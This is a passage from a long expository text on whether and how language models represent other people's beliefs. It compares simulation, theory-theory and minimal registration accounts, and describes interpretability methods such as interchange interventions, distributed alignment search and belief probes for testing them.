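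In Heal's hybrid account, whether we use simulation or theory depends on what we are predicting. We can simulate people when one thought leads rationally to another, as when someone who wants sushi and knows which restaurant delivers decides to call it. We can't simulate the effects of a drug, which don't follow rationally from anything the person thinks, so we need information about what the drug does. Other hybrids rely mainly on theory and use simulation as a supplement. In *Simulating Minds*, Goldman also gives theory some role in mindreading.

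In the keys story, a hybrid could use a principle such as "people know about what they watched" to select the events Anna knows about, then use the model's ordinary story tracking to work out where she thinks the keys are. Altering the principle should change the model's answers about what Anna thinks but not its answers about where the keys are. Altering the model's reasoning about containers should change both. Both results would be consistent with a hybrid, and together they would show what each process contributes.

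### The worry that the theories collapse into each other

Some philosophers think the two theories were never really different. Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, the answer depends on his knowledge of physics. Pretending to have someone else's beliefs should likewise depend on his knowledge of psychology, which would make simulation a way of using a theory.

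Heal and Goldman replied that predicting a person differs from predicting a bridge, because a system can predict another that is similar enough by running its own process from the same starting point, without any description of that process. Frank Jackson objected that the simulator must at least assume that people are alike, which is already a small theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one answer, that the similarity has to exist but nobody has to know about it, just as salt dissolves in water whether or not anyone knows the chemistry.

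Training on human text gives some reason to expect that a language model will draw the conclusions people draw, but the model may also reason in ways that people do not. A model that simulates people would then make systematic errors about them wherever its reasoning differs from theirs.

Heal raises a harder version of the problem by imagining that you could disconnect your heart, feed it pretend inputs and use the results to predict how other people's hearts will behave. Changing one feature of your heart would change a whole group of predictions, just as changing one axiom of a theory would. By the usual standard for tacit knowledge, you would therefore have a tacit theory of hearts just because you have a heart you can consult. A model that consulted its own reasoning about Anna would have a tacit theory of belief in the same sense.

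Stich and Nichols avoid this by asking where the information is stored. As Davies reports, they count mindreading as theory only if it draws on information stored outside the system people use to make their own decisions. Oddly, someone with two copies of the same principles, one for themselves and one for others, would then count as using a theory. Heal doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on this. She prefers to ask whether thinking about thoughts is a separate ability from thinking about their subject matter, and holds that it is an extension of the same ability.

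Where the information is located still matters for explaining a particular network, and researchers can investigate it with interventions. If they can change what the model attributes to others without changing its own conclusions, and also do the reverse, the two processes are separate in Stich and Nichols's sense. Behaviour alone is unlikely to settle whether they are separate. For example, inferring Anna's belief from her action with Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how she would act given her belief and desire. A model could get this estimate from a theory of how people plan, or by running its own planning on her belief and desire. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed this kind of inference as a formal account of how people understand actions, and Gordon points out that they accept that a simulation account would fit their data just as well.

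## What minimal accounts require: tracking without a concept of belief

According to minimal accounts, an observer can predict where Anna will look without having a concept of belief or simulating her. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, compare this to avoiding toxic food. Someone who doesn't know what a toxin is can still avoid most toxic food by its smell. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether "belief has something like an odour". The observer would have to track something simpler than belief that matches it often enough to be useful.

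The question in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?* (Apperly and Butterfill, 2009) came partly from a puzzle about infants. In one experiment the paper discusses, 15-month-olds watched an actor see a slice of watermelon in one box and then miss its move to another. They looked longer when she reached into the box that now held it, as if this surprised them. Yet most children cannot correctly answer a false-belief question until about age four. Attributing beliefs also ought to be hard, because any fact might bear on what someone believes. Apperly and Butterfill think infants are more likely to be tracking something that takes less effort to track.

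### From what Anna has seen to where she will go

Butterfill and Apperly build their substitute in steps, starting with an observer who represents only people's movements. The observer first learns to group movements by the outcome they serve. When Anna walks to a drawer and opens it, the two movements belong together because both serve to get the keys. That outcome is the goal, and the observer can represent it without attributing an intention to Anna.

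Next, the observer tracks Anna's **field**, the set of objects that are close enough to her, well enough lit and not behind a barrier. Anna **encounters** an object when it is in her field. This is roughly the same as seeing it, but the definition includes only physical facts, not how the object looks to her. The observer also assumes that nobody can act on an object they have never encountered.

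This assumption could explain some of what chimpanzees do. In a 2001 experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food while a barrier blocked a dominant rival's view. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often than when the rival had also watched. In another condition, the rival saw the food being hidden but didn't see it moved later. The low-ranking chimpanzee again went for the food more often than when the rival had seen everything. The assumption about encounters doesn't explain this second result, because the rival had encountered the food.

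Butterfill and Apperly therefore add **registration**. Anna registers an object at a place if that is where she most recently encountered it. A registration outlasts the encounter and can be incorrect, since someone may have moved the object. The observer treats correct registration as a condition of success, and so expects Anna to get the keys only if they are where she registers them. This lets the observer predict that the rival chimpanzee will fail, but not where it will go. To predict where it will go, the observer has to treat registration as a cause of action, so that an agent who is trying to get an object is expected to act as if it were where the agent registers it.

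| Event | Are the keys in Anna's field? | Where Anna registers them | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna sees the keys in the drawer | yes | drawer | drawer |
| Anna leaves the room | no | drawer | drawer |
| Ben moves the keys to the bag | no | drawer | bag |
| Anna comes back for the keys | no | drawer | bag |

The observer predicts that Anna will go to the drawer and will not find the keys there. If Anna had watched Ben put the keys in the bag, they would have been in her field, and both her registration and the observer's prediction would have changed to "bag". By following these rules, the observer passes the false-belief story and its true-belief control without ever representing a belief as such.

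### Where registration and belief come apart

An observer who relies on registrations should make characteristic mistakes. Apperly and Butterfill compare these with the limits of infants' sense of number. After watching someone put two or three objects in a box, 14-month-olds are likely to search it two or three times, but after watching four go in they tend to search only once. Apperly and Butterfill call this kind of failure a signature limit. It comes from how one particular system works, so it can reveal which system someone is using.

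The clearest signature limit of registration concerns identity. Registration relates Anna to an object, however she thinks of it. If she registers a parcel in the hall, and the parcel is a gift she saw earlier, she registers the gift in the hall. The same inference is not valid for belief, as with Ben and the masked singer.

Suppose Ben wraps a box in gold paper on the front and plain brown paper on the back. Anna sees the gold side on a shelf and thinks the box is a gift. While she is out, Ben moves it to the hall table and turns it round, so when she comes home she sees the brown side and thinks it is a parcel. She goes out again, and Ben puts the box in the car. Where does Anna think the gift is?

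| How the observer answers | Anna doesn't know the gift is the parcel | Anna knows, because she watched Ben wrap it |
|---|---|---|
| By attributing beliefs | shelf | hall table |
| By tracking registrations | hall table | hall table |
| By recalling where Anna saw something called "the gift" | shelf | shelf |
| By reporting where it really is | car | car |

The final move to the car distinguishes an observer who tracks registrations from one who reports where the object really is. The version in which Anna knows is especially important for language models, because a story has to use some word for the object. A model that stored each sighting under the word used for the object would answer "shelf" when Anna is ignorant, and so appear to understand her mistake, but it would also wrongly answer "shelf" when she knows.

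The same definition sets other limits. Registrations cannot capture a belief that there are no keys in the drawer, a belief about a cat that Ben has only pretended to buy, or what Anna thinks Ben thinks. An observer who tracks only registrations could work out that Anna sees a numeral on the table, but not that she sees a 9 where Ben, sitting opposite, sees a 6. Apperly and Butterfill allow people to register properties other than location, but not in indefinitely complex combinations. Such an observer might keep track of large melons and of yellow melons, but probably not of large yellow melons.

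### Two systems, and how well the evidence has held up

Apperly and Butterfill propose that people have two systems for mindreading. An efficient one, present in infancy and still active in adults, tracks registrations. A more flexible one attributes beliefs, but takes years to develop and makes heavy demands on memory and attention.

Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, review the evidence for signature limits. In one study, adults counted the dots they could see on a wall while an avatar looked at all or only some of them. They were slower and made more mistakes when the avatar saw fewer dots than they did, even though its view was irrelevant. When the task involved numerals that look different from the other side, such as 6 and 9, neither children nor adults showed this automatic interference. Participants seem to have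 tracked what someone else saw, but not how it looked to that person.

Another study used one robot that was red on one side and blue on the other. An agent saw the blue side go into one box and the red side come out and enter another, so she had reason to think a blue robot was still in the first box. Because she preferred blue, she should have reached into the first box. Three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked at the second box, where the robot actually was. When asked, most adults and the four-year-olds correctly said where she would reach. The same participants had looked in the right place when the agent had an ordinary false belief about location. The two-systems claim predicts this pattern, in which eye movements follow the agent's registrations and spoken answers follow her beliefs.

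The infant evidence has held up less well. Zimmer's dissertation on implicit theory of mind lists two failed replications of the watermelon experiment and five of *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds* (2007), in which 25-month-olds looked in advance to where a mistaken actor would reach. A 2019 meta-analysis found signs of publication bias, and an earlier review found that failed and partial replications outnumbered successes once it included unpublished studies. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested a simpler distinction than false belief, between an agent who knows something and one who does not, across many laboratories. The anticipatory looks of 703 adults differed between the two cases, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not differ as predicted.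 The researchers could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the task failed to reveal it.

Researchers also disagree about how separate the systems are. Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, found that spontaneous belief tracking activates two brain regions also used in explicit reasoning about mental states. This fits poorly with two fully separate systems, although one region can support several processes. Christensen and Michael argue that registrations are too inflexible to explain what infants do, and propose several cooperating systems. Defenders of early mindreading think that infants already attribute beliefs, and that three-year-olds fail spoken tasks because they struggle to hold back their own knowledge.

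If the infant findings turn out to be wrong, there is less reason to propose two systems. The construction would be unaffected, because Butterfill and Apperly ask what someone could represent, not what infants do represent. That possibility is what matters for language models. The two-systems claim gives no particular reason to expect models to rely on registrations, since people use the flexible system to answer direct verbal questions, and models are normally tested with such questions.

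### Is registration too little, or too much?

Spaulding (2013), in *Commentary on “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”*, argues that Butterfill and Apperly have not shown how their account differs from one based on rules about behaviour. Some psychologists think infants and animals use rules such as "people look for objects where they last left them". Like registration, such a rule relates an agent, an object and a place. Spaulding thinks a behaviour-rules theorist could accept all of Butterfill and Apperly's principles without contradiction.

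Butterfill answered in an online discussion of the paper, *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*. He argued that an observer who uses registrations treats them as caused by encounters, as causing actions, and as distinct from both. A registration is therefore an intervening variable, which the observer places between what happens to Anna and what she does. Butterfill and Apperly also think the dots experiment is hard to explain by behaviour rules, because these rules link one piece of behaviour to another and never produce a description of the avatar's view that could interfere with the participant's own.

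Zawidzki, in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”*, doubts that registrations have to be intervening variables. Butterfill and Apperly treat a goal as an outcome that does not yet exist, without locating it inside the agent. Zawidzki asks why an incorrect registration couldn't likewise be a relation to a situation that does not exist. He also asks what separates representing beliefs from tracking them very reliably. Butterfill conceded that being an intervening variable does not make something mental, since something a person has swallowed can also intervene between two pieces of behaviour. Because registrations can be correct or incorrect, he also withdrew the paper's outright claim that they are not representations.

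Zawidzki's most useful objection here is that an observer could pass the identity test without attributing a belief about identity. The observer could get both versions of the story right by treating the gold and brown sides of Ben's box as two objects stuck together, and Anna as having failed to register the connection. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence for belief attribution than Butterfill and Apperly suggest, though consistently answering "hall table" would still be good evidence for registration.

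According to *Children's grasp of the aspectuality of beliefs*, Hannes Rakoczy holds that nobody understands what beliefs are without some grasp of their aspectuality, meaning that a belief presents its object in one way and not another. This limits what the minimal account can claim, because an observer who fails the gift story for lack of that grasp does not understand belief, however many ordinary false-belief tasks they pass. One worry about Rakoczy's own experiments was that young children might fail because they do not understand identity. Butterfill replied that even 14-month-olds understand enough about it.

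Cecilia Heyes thinks even an account based on registration overstates what infants do. She uses the term submentalizing for general processes, such as attention and memory, that produce behaviour resembling mindreading without representing anything about another agent's mind. According to Zimmer, Heyes attributes infants' apparent success on false-belief tasks to how novel the colours, shapes and movements are compared with what they saw earlier. A similar explanation of the dots experiment is that the avatar simply draws people's attention towards the side it faces.

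A reply in the symposium, apparently by Apperly, describes a control in which a stick with one yellow side replaced the avatar. Participants sometimes had to count the dots on the yellow side, which should have taught them to attend to it, but the stick did not interfere with their judgements in the same way. Low and colleagues cite another study in which an avatar interfered only when people believed it could see. These results count against a simple attention effect in adults, but they do not resolve the doubts about the infant experiments.

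A language model could submentalize too, for example by answering "drawer" only because that word appeared in the same sentence as "Anna". Researchers can check for this by keeping the wording near her name almost the same and changing only what she could see. For example, she could face Ben in one version and the wall in the other while he moves the keys.

### Tests for a registration tracker

The symposium reply also suggests looking for signature limits to tell whether a robot or computer program has a minimal theory of mind. It argues that any workable program would have to simplify, and that its simplifications would cause characteristic failures. With access to a model's activations, researchers can also look for the registrations themselves.

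The model should have a stored record that links an agent, an object and a place, such as Anna, the keys and the drawer. Experimenters have found records in language models that link agents, objects and states. Replacing "drawer" with "bag" in this record should change the model's answer about where Anna will look. If the keys are in fact in the bag, the model should also now answer that she will find them, because correct registration is a condition of success. Its answers about where the keys are, where Ben will look for them and where Anna will look for her phone should stay the same.

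A belief variable would also pass this test. Researchers can't easily distinguish registration from belief by checking whether Anna's record changes when Ben phones her about the move, either. In the symposium, Butterfill allowed registrations to have sources other than encounters, partly because some infant experiments seem to require it. Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on the other tests to make the distinction.

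**Failure on identity.** In the version of the gift story where Anna doesn't know that the gift is the parcel, a registration tracker should answer that she thinks the gift is on the hall table. Researchers could then replace "hall table" with "garage" in the model's record for Anna and the parcel. If the model tracks registrations, its answer about the gift should also change to "garage", because the gift and the parcel are one object with one record. If it attributes beliefs, only its answer about the parcel should change. When Anna knows that the gift is the parcel, both answers should change whether the model tracks registrations or attributes beliefs.

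A wrong answer is informative only if the model understands the rest of the story. Butterfill recommends comparing belief questions with equally hard questions that do not involve belief, and checking that the subject understands the topic. The model should therefore be able to say that the gift and the parcel are the same box, and to answer an equally long question about where the box has been. The same controls would apply to a story about a 6 that looks like a 9 from Anna's side.

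A registration tracker can't flexibly combine a person's beliefs to predict what she will do. Suppose Anna thinks that her keys are in the drawer, that the drawer is locked and that Ben can open it. She is wrong about the lock. Someone who attributes all these beliefs to her will predict that she goes to Ben first, while a registration tracker will predict that she goes to the drawer. Now suppose researchers replace the model's representation of her belief about the lock with one in which she thinks the drawer is unlocked. If the model combines beliefs, its prediction should change from Ben to the drawer, whereas a registration tracker should predict the drawer both before and after the replacement.

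One example would not be enough, because Apperly and Butterfill allow registrations to interact in ways that a fixed rule can describe. A model might have such a rule for locked containers, or for people who want to avoid their keys. A model would support a minimal account if it handled a few familiar combinations but failed when a story required a new one, even though it could represent each attitude separately. Registrations cannot be nested, so a tracker should fail as soon as one belief is about another, and poor performance on deeply nested beliefs is therefore not enough evidence either.

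### Whether a registration tracker has theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly distinguish a theory of mind ability from the cognition behind it. They define it as an ability that exists partly because it brings benefits that depend on facts about other minds. A thief who steals only when nobody's eyes are in view has such an ability, even if she has no idea what seeing is. A language model plausibly meets this definition, since training rewards it for predicting text about people who act on their beliefs. A model that submentalizes would also meet it.

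Theory of mind cognition requires representing mental states as such. Whether a registration tracker does so depends on whether registration is a mental state. Butterfill and Apperly said it is, because it is an intervening variable with some of the causal roles of belief. Butterfill later gave up that criterion and said only that registration is a mental state or something like one, and that using it is theory of mind cognition or something like it. Zawidzki would prefer to call the use of registration a separate kind of social ability.

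On the minimal account, a language model that stored registrations but failed the identity and combination tests would have a minimal theory of mind in this qualified sense. It would track Anna's beliefs in ordinary stories without representing them as beliefs. It would lack what Butterfill and Apperly call full-blown theory of mind, which requires representing beliefs, desires and intentions as such and using them to explain why people act.

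## Turning the three theories into causal models that can be tested

Theory-theory, simulation theory and minimal accounts each imply tests of a language model, but a theory stated in prose often doesn't specify what the language model should answer after a particular intervention. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by rewriting the theory as a causal model, a small explicit algorithm with named variables. They then intervene on both the algorithm and the language model and check whether the two respond in the same way.

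*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory behind this method. A causal model has variables, a set of possible values for each, and a rule for computing each variable from others. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and fixing its value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that matching interventions always have matching effects.

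Suppose an algorithm has a variable for the place where Anna thinks the keys are. In one story, the base, its value is "drawer". In another, the source, it is "cupboard". Researchers first work out on paper what the algorithm answers about the base story if this variable takes its value from the source, which is "cupboard". They then make the matching interchange intervention on the network and see whether it also answers "cupboard". After doing this for N pairs of stories, they calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

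IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[network's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap]

The term in brackets is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't, so the score is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

This differs from ordinary accuracy because the expected answer after a swap may be wrong for both stories. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in an experiment on stories where two characters each fill a container with a drink. If the copied activations hold the name of a drink, the network should answer with the drink from the source story. If they hold only a pointer to the first or second drink mentioned, it should answer with the other drink in the base story, which is wrong for both stories and which the network is unlikely to give by accident.

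### Finding the activations to swap

A network can answer every question correctly and still fail to match an algorithm, sometimes only because researchers swapped the wrong part. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes whether two statements are both true. Let the statements be "the lights are on" (x₁) and "Anna is facing Ben" (x₂), so that the output is whether she sees him move the keys. Each is 1 if true and 0 if false. The network has two hidden neurons,

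h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right in all four cases.

The obvious algorithm has one variable for the lights and one for the direction Anna faces. Suppose we match the lights variable to h₁. In the base case, the lights are off and Anna is facing Ben, which gives h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94. In the source case, the lights are on and Anna is facing Ben, which gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Copying the lights variable from source to base should change the answer to "yes". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still answers "no". Each neuron's value depends on both the lights and the direction Anna faces, so copying h₁ transferred only part of the information about the lights.

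If we rotate the two axes by 20 degrees, each new axis holds exactly one statement. Swapping along the first new axis gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm was right, but the first attempt matched it to the wrong axes.

In a real network, with thousands of numbers at each word position, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns it. If h(base) and h(source) are the activations at the same place in the two runs, and U is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one, the swap is

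h(new) = h(base) + UUᵀ(h(source) − h(base)).

This replaces the part of the base activations that lies along those k directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The search starts with arbitrary directions, makes many swaps, and gradually adjusts U so that the network's answers move towards the ones the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. Researchers still have to choose the layer, the word position and k, although a later version of the method, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns k.

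Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, as when both pairs match or both differ. An algorithm with one variable for each pair reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00. When they matched its variables to groups of whole neurons instead, the best score was 0.73. The search can find structure that examining single neurons would miss, but it is trained only to find ways to make the algorithm being tested fit the network.

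### Three algorithms for the keys story

The three algorithms below are deliberately simple, and a defender of any of the theories could add to them.

**Theory**
1. Collect the events Anna saw or heard about. Call them E.
2. Work out her belief B from E, using stored principles about what people come to believe.
3. Work out her desire D from the story.
4. If the question is what she thinks, answer B. If it is where she will go, predict this from B and D, using a stored principle about how people act.

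**Simulation**
1. Collect E in the same way.
2. Compute L = T(E), where T is the function the model applies to all the events in the story to get the keys' real location.
3. Work out D in the same way.
4. If the question is what she thinks, answer L. If it is where she will go, feed L and D into the process the model would use to make its own decision.

The registration model keeps an entry for Anna and the keys. Whenever the keys are in her field, the model replaces the location in the entry with their current one. It answers with the location in the entry, whether the question is what she thinks or where she will go.

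The first algorithm is a small belief-desire-intention model, a type that *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) treats as one form of theory-theory.

In the original story, Anna's evidence is that the keys were in the drawer. The theory algorithm gives her a belief that they are there, T applied to her evidence gives "drawer", and the entry for her and the keys contains "drawer". Researchers standardly make two kinds of swap. In the first, they copy in the information that Anna saw the move, and all three algorithms then answer "bag". In the second, they replace "drawer" with a place from another story, such as "cupboard". The answer then becomes "cupboard", whether the place is the value of B, of L or of an entry. A perfect score on a thousand swaps of these two kinds would therefore support all three theories equally.

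The last three rows of the table give swaps on which the algorithms differ. Each cell shows the answer before and after the swap.

| Swap | Question | Theory | Simulation | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna saw the move | Where will she look? | drawer → bag | drawer → bag | drawer → bag |
| The place becomes "cupboard" | Where will she look? | drawer → cupboard | drawer → cupboard | drawer → cupboard |
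| Anna wants to avoid the keys | Where will she go for a pen? | drawer → bag | drawer → bag | drawer → drawer |
| The model loses the rule that contents move with containers | Where does she think the keys are? | car → car | car → kitchen | kitchen → kitchen |
| The place where Anna saw the parcel becomes "garage" | Where does she think the gift is? | shelf → shelf | shelf → shelf | hall table → garage |

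In the story about the pens, where Anna missed the move, the swap changes her desire from finding her keys to avoiding them. The first two algorithms then predict that she will go to the bag. The registration algorithm cannot represent an aversion, so it still predicts that she will go to the place recorded in the entry. Giving it a special rule for avoidance would remove this difference, and researchers would then need less familiar combinations of attitudes to tell the algorithms apart.

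One intervention changes the model's own inference rule, T, instead of fixing the value of a variable. The general theory of Geiger and colleagues allows this because it covers changes to the mechanisms that compute variables. In the story where Anna watches Ben carry her keys to the car in a closed bag, only the simulation algorithm's answer changes, because it uses T for Anna too. The registration algorithm answers "kitchen" both before and after the change, because that is where Anna last saw the keys themselves. Researchers therefore have to record each algorithm's answer before and after the change.

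Only this row separates theory from simulation, and only if the theory contains its own principles about other people's inferences. If the theory relies on the model's general reasoning, researchers would have to examine the intermediate steps instead.

**The identity case**, the version of the gift story in which Anna doesn't know that the gift is the parcel, separates registration from the other two algorithms. The prediction for simulation assumes that the model has kept its own knowledge that the gift is the parcel out of E. If that knowledge leaks in, the simulation algorithm will also answer "hall table" and then "garage", so a result that looks like registration could come from simulation with a leak. Researchers could look for other signs of leakage, such as whether the model also attributes to Anna facts that she had no way of learning.

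### How the wrong algorithm can score 0.90

Suppose a network follows the theory algorithm exactly, and researchers test it on 100 pairs of stories (the numbers here are invented). The theory and registration algorithms predict the same answer on 90 pairs and different answers on the other 10.

| | 90 pairs with the same prediction | 10 pairs with different predictions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
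| Theory algorithm | 90 correct | 10 correct | 1.00 |
| Registration algorithm | 90 correct | 0 correct | 0.90 |

A researcher who tested only the registration algorithm might conclude from its score of 0.90 that the network tracks registrations. Testing both algorithms would help, but real scores are rarely perfect, and a gap of 0.10 could have other causes. In the experiment on pairs of objects, for example, the score of a single algorithm rose from 0.88 to 1.00 when Geiger and colleagues increased k from one direction to eight. The difference is much clearer on the 10 pairs where the algorithms' predictions differ, with scores of 1.00 and 0, so researchers should report the scores on these pairs separately.

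Geiger and colleagues found a real case of this in BERT, an older language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 1.00. A rival that stored only which word appeared in the first sentence scored up to 0.96. But the researchers could split the directions they had found for the first algorithm almost perfectly into a part for each word. So what looked like a variable for the relation between the words seemed to be just the two words, stored separately.

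An apparent belief variable could turn out the same way. A swap that changes Anna's belief from "drawer" to "bag" might copy two separate facts, that the keys moved and that she was watching, which later layers combine only when a question requires it. A second search inside the variable, like the one on BERT, would test for this. If the variable splits into those two facts, the network has stored Anna's evidence there, and researchers would have to look for her belief in later layers.

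There is also a systematic way to choose swaps on which the candidates disagree. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure that picks an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, discards the candidates that predict wrongly, and repeats until no permitted intervention separates those left. They tested it on networks that read handwritten digits printed in coloured ink, where the colour always matched the size of the number. The networks made no errors on new images of this kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits so that shape and colour no longer matched, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time.

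The procedure guarantees agreement only if one of the candidates is correct. Khanzadeh and colleagues found that its conclusions could be wrong without warning when a network bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these failures. The same could happen with theories of mindreading, since a language model might use none of the three algorithms. Researchers should therefore include some swaps chosen without regard to any theory, as well as those that distinguish the three.

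### Whether any network can match any algorithm

A more basic objection is that a good match may reveal nothing about the network at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers place no limits on how they map a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, almost any network that solves a task matches almost any algorithm for it. The proof makes five assumptions:

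- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose each version of Anna's story produces a distinct pattern of activations. An unrestricted map could then work like a huge lookup table. It could match both patterns to their stories, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and select a pattern that makes the network give that answer. The map would contain all the reasoning about Anna, so researchers could get a perfect score for the theory, simulation and registration algorithms in turn, even on swaps for which the three predict different answers.

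Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even without the last assumption. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a passage that introduces Kristi and Juana. Using flexible non-linear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps also fitted the algorithm to two small trained models that could not do the task.

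Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in older debates, arguing that under a loose enough definition of computation, ordinary physical objects would count as running programs that nobody thinks they run. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. A claim that a network runs an algorithm is then incomplete until researchers say which maps they allowed. Geiger and colleagues think this choice should depend on what helps predict the network's behaviour in new cases. In practice, researchers use four safeguards.

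**Linear maps.** Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, which cannot act as a lookup table of stories. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly followed the model's ability. This suggests that linear maps find something the model has learned, although the researchers say they cannot justify that intuition formally. However, a network may store some variables in a non-linear form, which a rotation would miss.

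Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable that should not exist, one that makes a verb plural when its subject is a woman. They found a linear map that seemed to reveal it in a 1-billion-parameter model. The model had one direction that differed between men and women and an unrelated direction that controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The map tied the two together, so copying a difference in gender pushed the verb towards the plural. This map was slightly more flexible than a rotation, but they also proved that rotations can have the same problem under stricter conditions.

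In the keys story, one direction might vary with whether Anna was in the room, and another might push the answer from "drawer" to "bag". A search could combine the two into what looked like a variable for Anna's belief, even if the model never used the first to set the second.

As a random baseline, researchers can swap the same number of randomly chosen directions and see how often the answer changes as predicted. They can also run the search on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues did this with their pairs of objects and found that the search could not raise the score in small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A baseline from a small network may therefore be too lenient for a large one, which has many accidental structures that the search can exploit.

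The effect of swapping activations along one direction can also be compared with the effect of swapping all the activations at the same place. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that swapping along one direction can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. In a case from that paper discussed in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping along one such direction reduced a model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing the component's whole output had no comparable effect. A larger effect from one direction than from the full swap is therefore a warning sign, but it is not conclusive, because a direction that the 2023 paper considers genuine also had a larger effect than the full swap.

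A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on held-out ones. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, but they did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. Testing a map on more stories of the same kind is therefore a weak check for memorisation.

A stronger test would find the directions that hold the place Anna has in mind using only standard swaps, on which all three algorithms agree, so that the search isn't biased towards any of them. Researchers could then swap the same directions in a story where Anna wants to avoid her keys, changing the place from "drawer" to "bag". The theory and simulation algorithms predict that her destination will change from the bag to the drawer, while the registration algorithm predicts that it will change from the drawer to the bag.

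The model's mistakes provide another test. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. If the model wrongly answers "bag" in the original story because it has misjudged what Anna believes, the supposed belief variable should contain "bag". If it contains "drawer", either the error arose later or the variable does not represent Anna's belief.

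**Ablation on ordinary inputs.** A swap shows that certain directions can control an answer, but the model may not normally use them. To test whether it does, researchers give the model an ordinary story, remove the part of its activations that lies along those directions, and see whether its answers get worse. *Parasite Features* includes such a test on two-digit addition. Researchers had used a linear map to find what looked like a variable for carrying the one in Llama-3.1-8B, and swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But the model could evidently add without it, since removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 99.1%.

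Other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a part that has been removed, so a small drop in performance is strong evidence, but not proof, against the claim that the model uses the variable. A large drop can also mislead, because removing part of the activations may leave the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Removing the same number of random directions helps to show whether the damage is specific to the variable.

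Steele and colleagues use all four safeguards in their work on belief. They allow only linear maps with perpendicular directions, compare their results with random directions, and test on items they did not use in the search. They also remove the directions that seem to select between belief and reality, and this disrupts the model's ordinary answers. These checks make it much more likely that the model uses what they found, but they don't distinguish between the three theories.

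## Do belief probes and steering vectors carry over to new tasks?

If a language model has a belief variable, then a direction that researchers find using stories about milk should also matter in stories about keys, and for questions about what people will do as well as what they think. Several groups have tested this by applying a probe or steering vector from one task to another. They have found some transfer, mostly between very similar tasks.

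### Reading a character's beliefs from attention heads

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) started this line of work with *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They studied two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, using stories from BigToM, a benchmark that GPT-4 helped create by writing scenarios from a common causal template. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, then either sees or doesn't see a coworker swap it for almond milk.

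After each story, Zhu and colleagues added a statement about the milk. They labelled it true or false from Noor's point of view, and again from an all-knowing observer's.

| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | true for Noor, true for the observer | false for Noor, true for the observer |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | false for Noor, false for the observer | true for Noor, false for the observer |

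They then trained a separate linear probe on the output of every attention head at the last word. In Mistral, probes on many heads could predict the observer's label, and the best was right 97.8% of the time. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's label. The ten best heads for her label were all in one layer, and the most accurate probe reached 78.3%, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. A probe that predicted both labels at once reached 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

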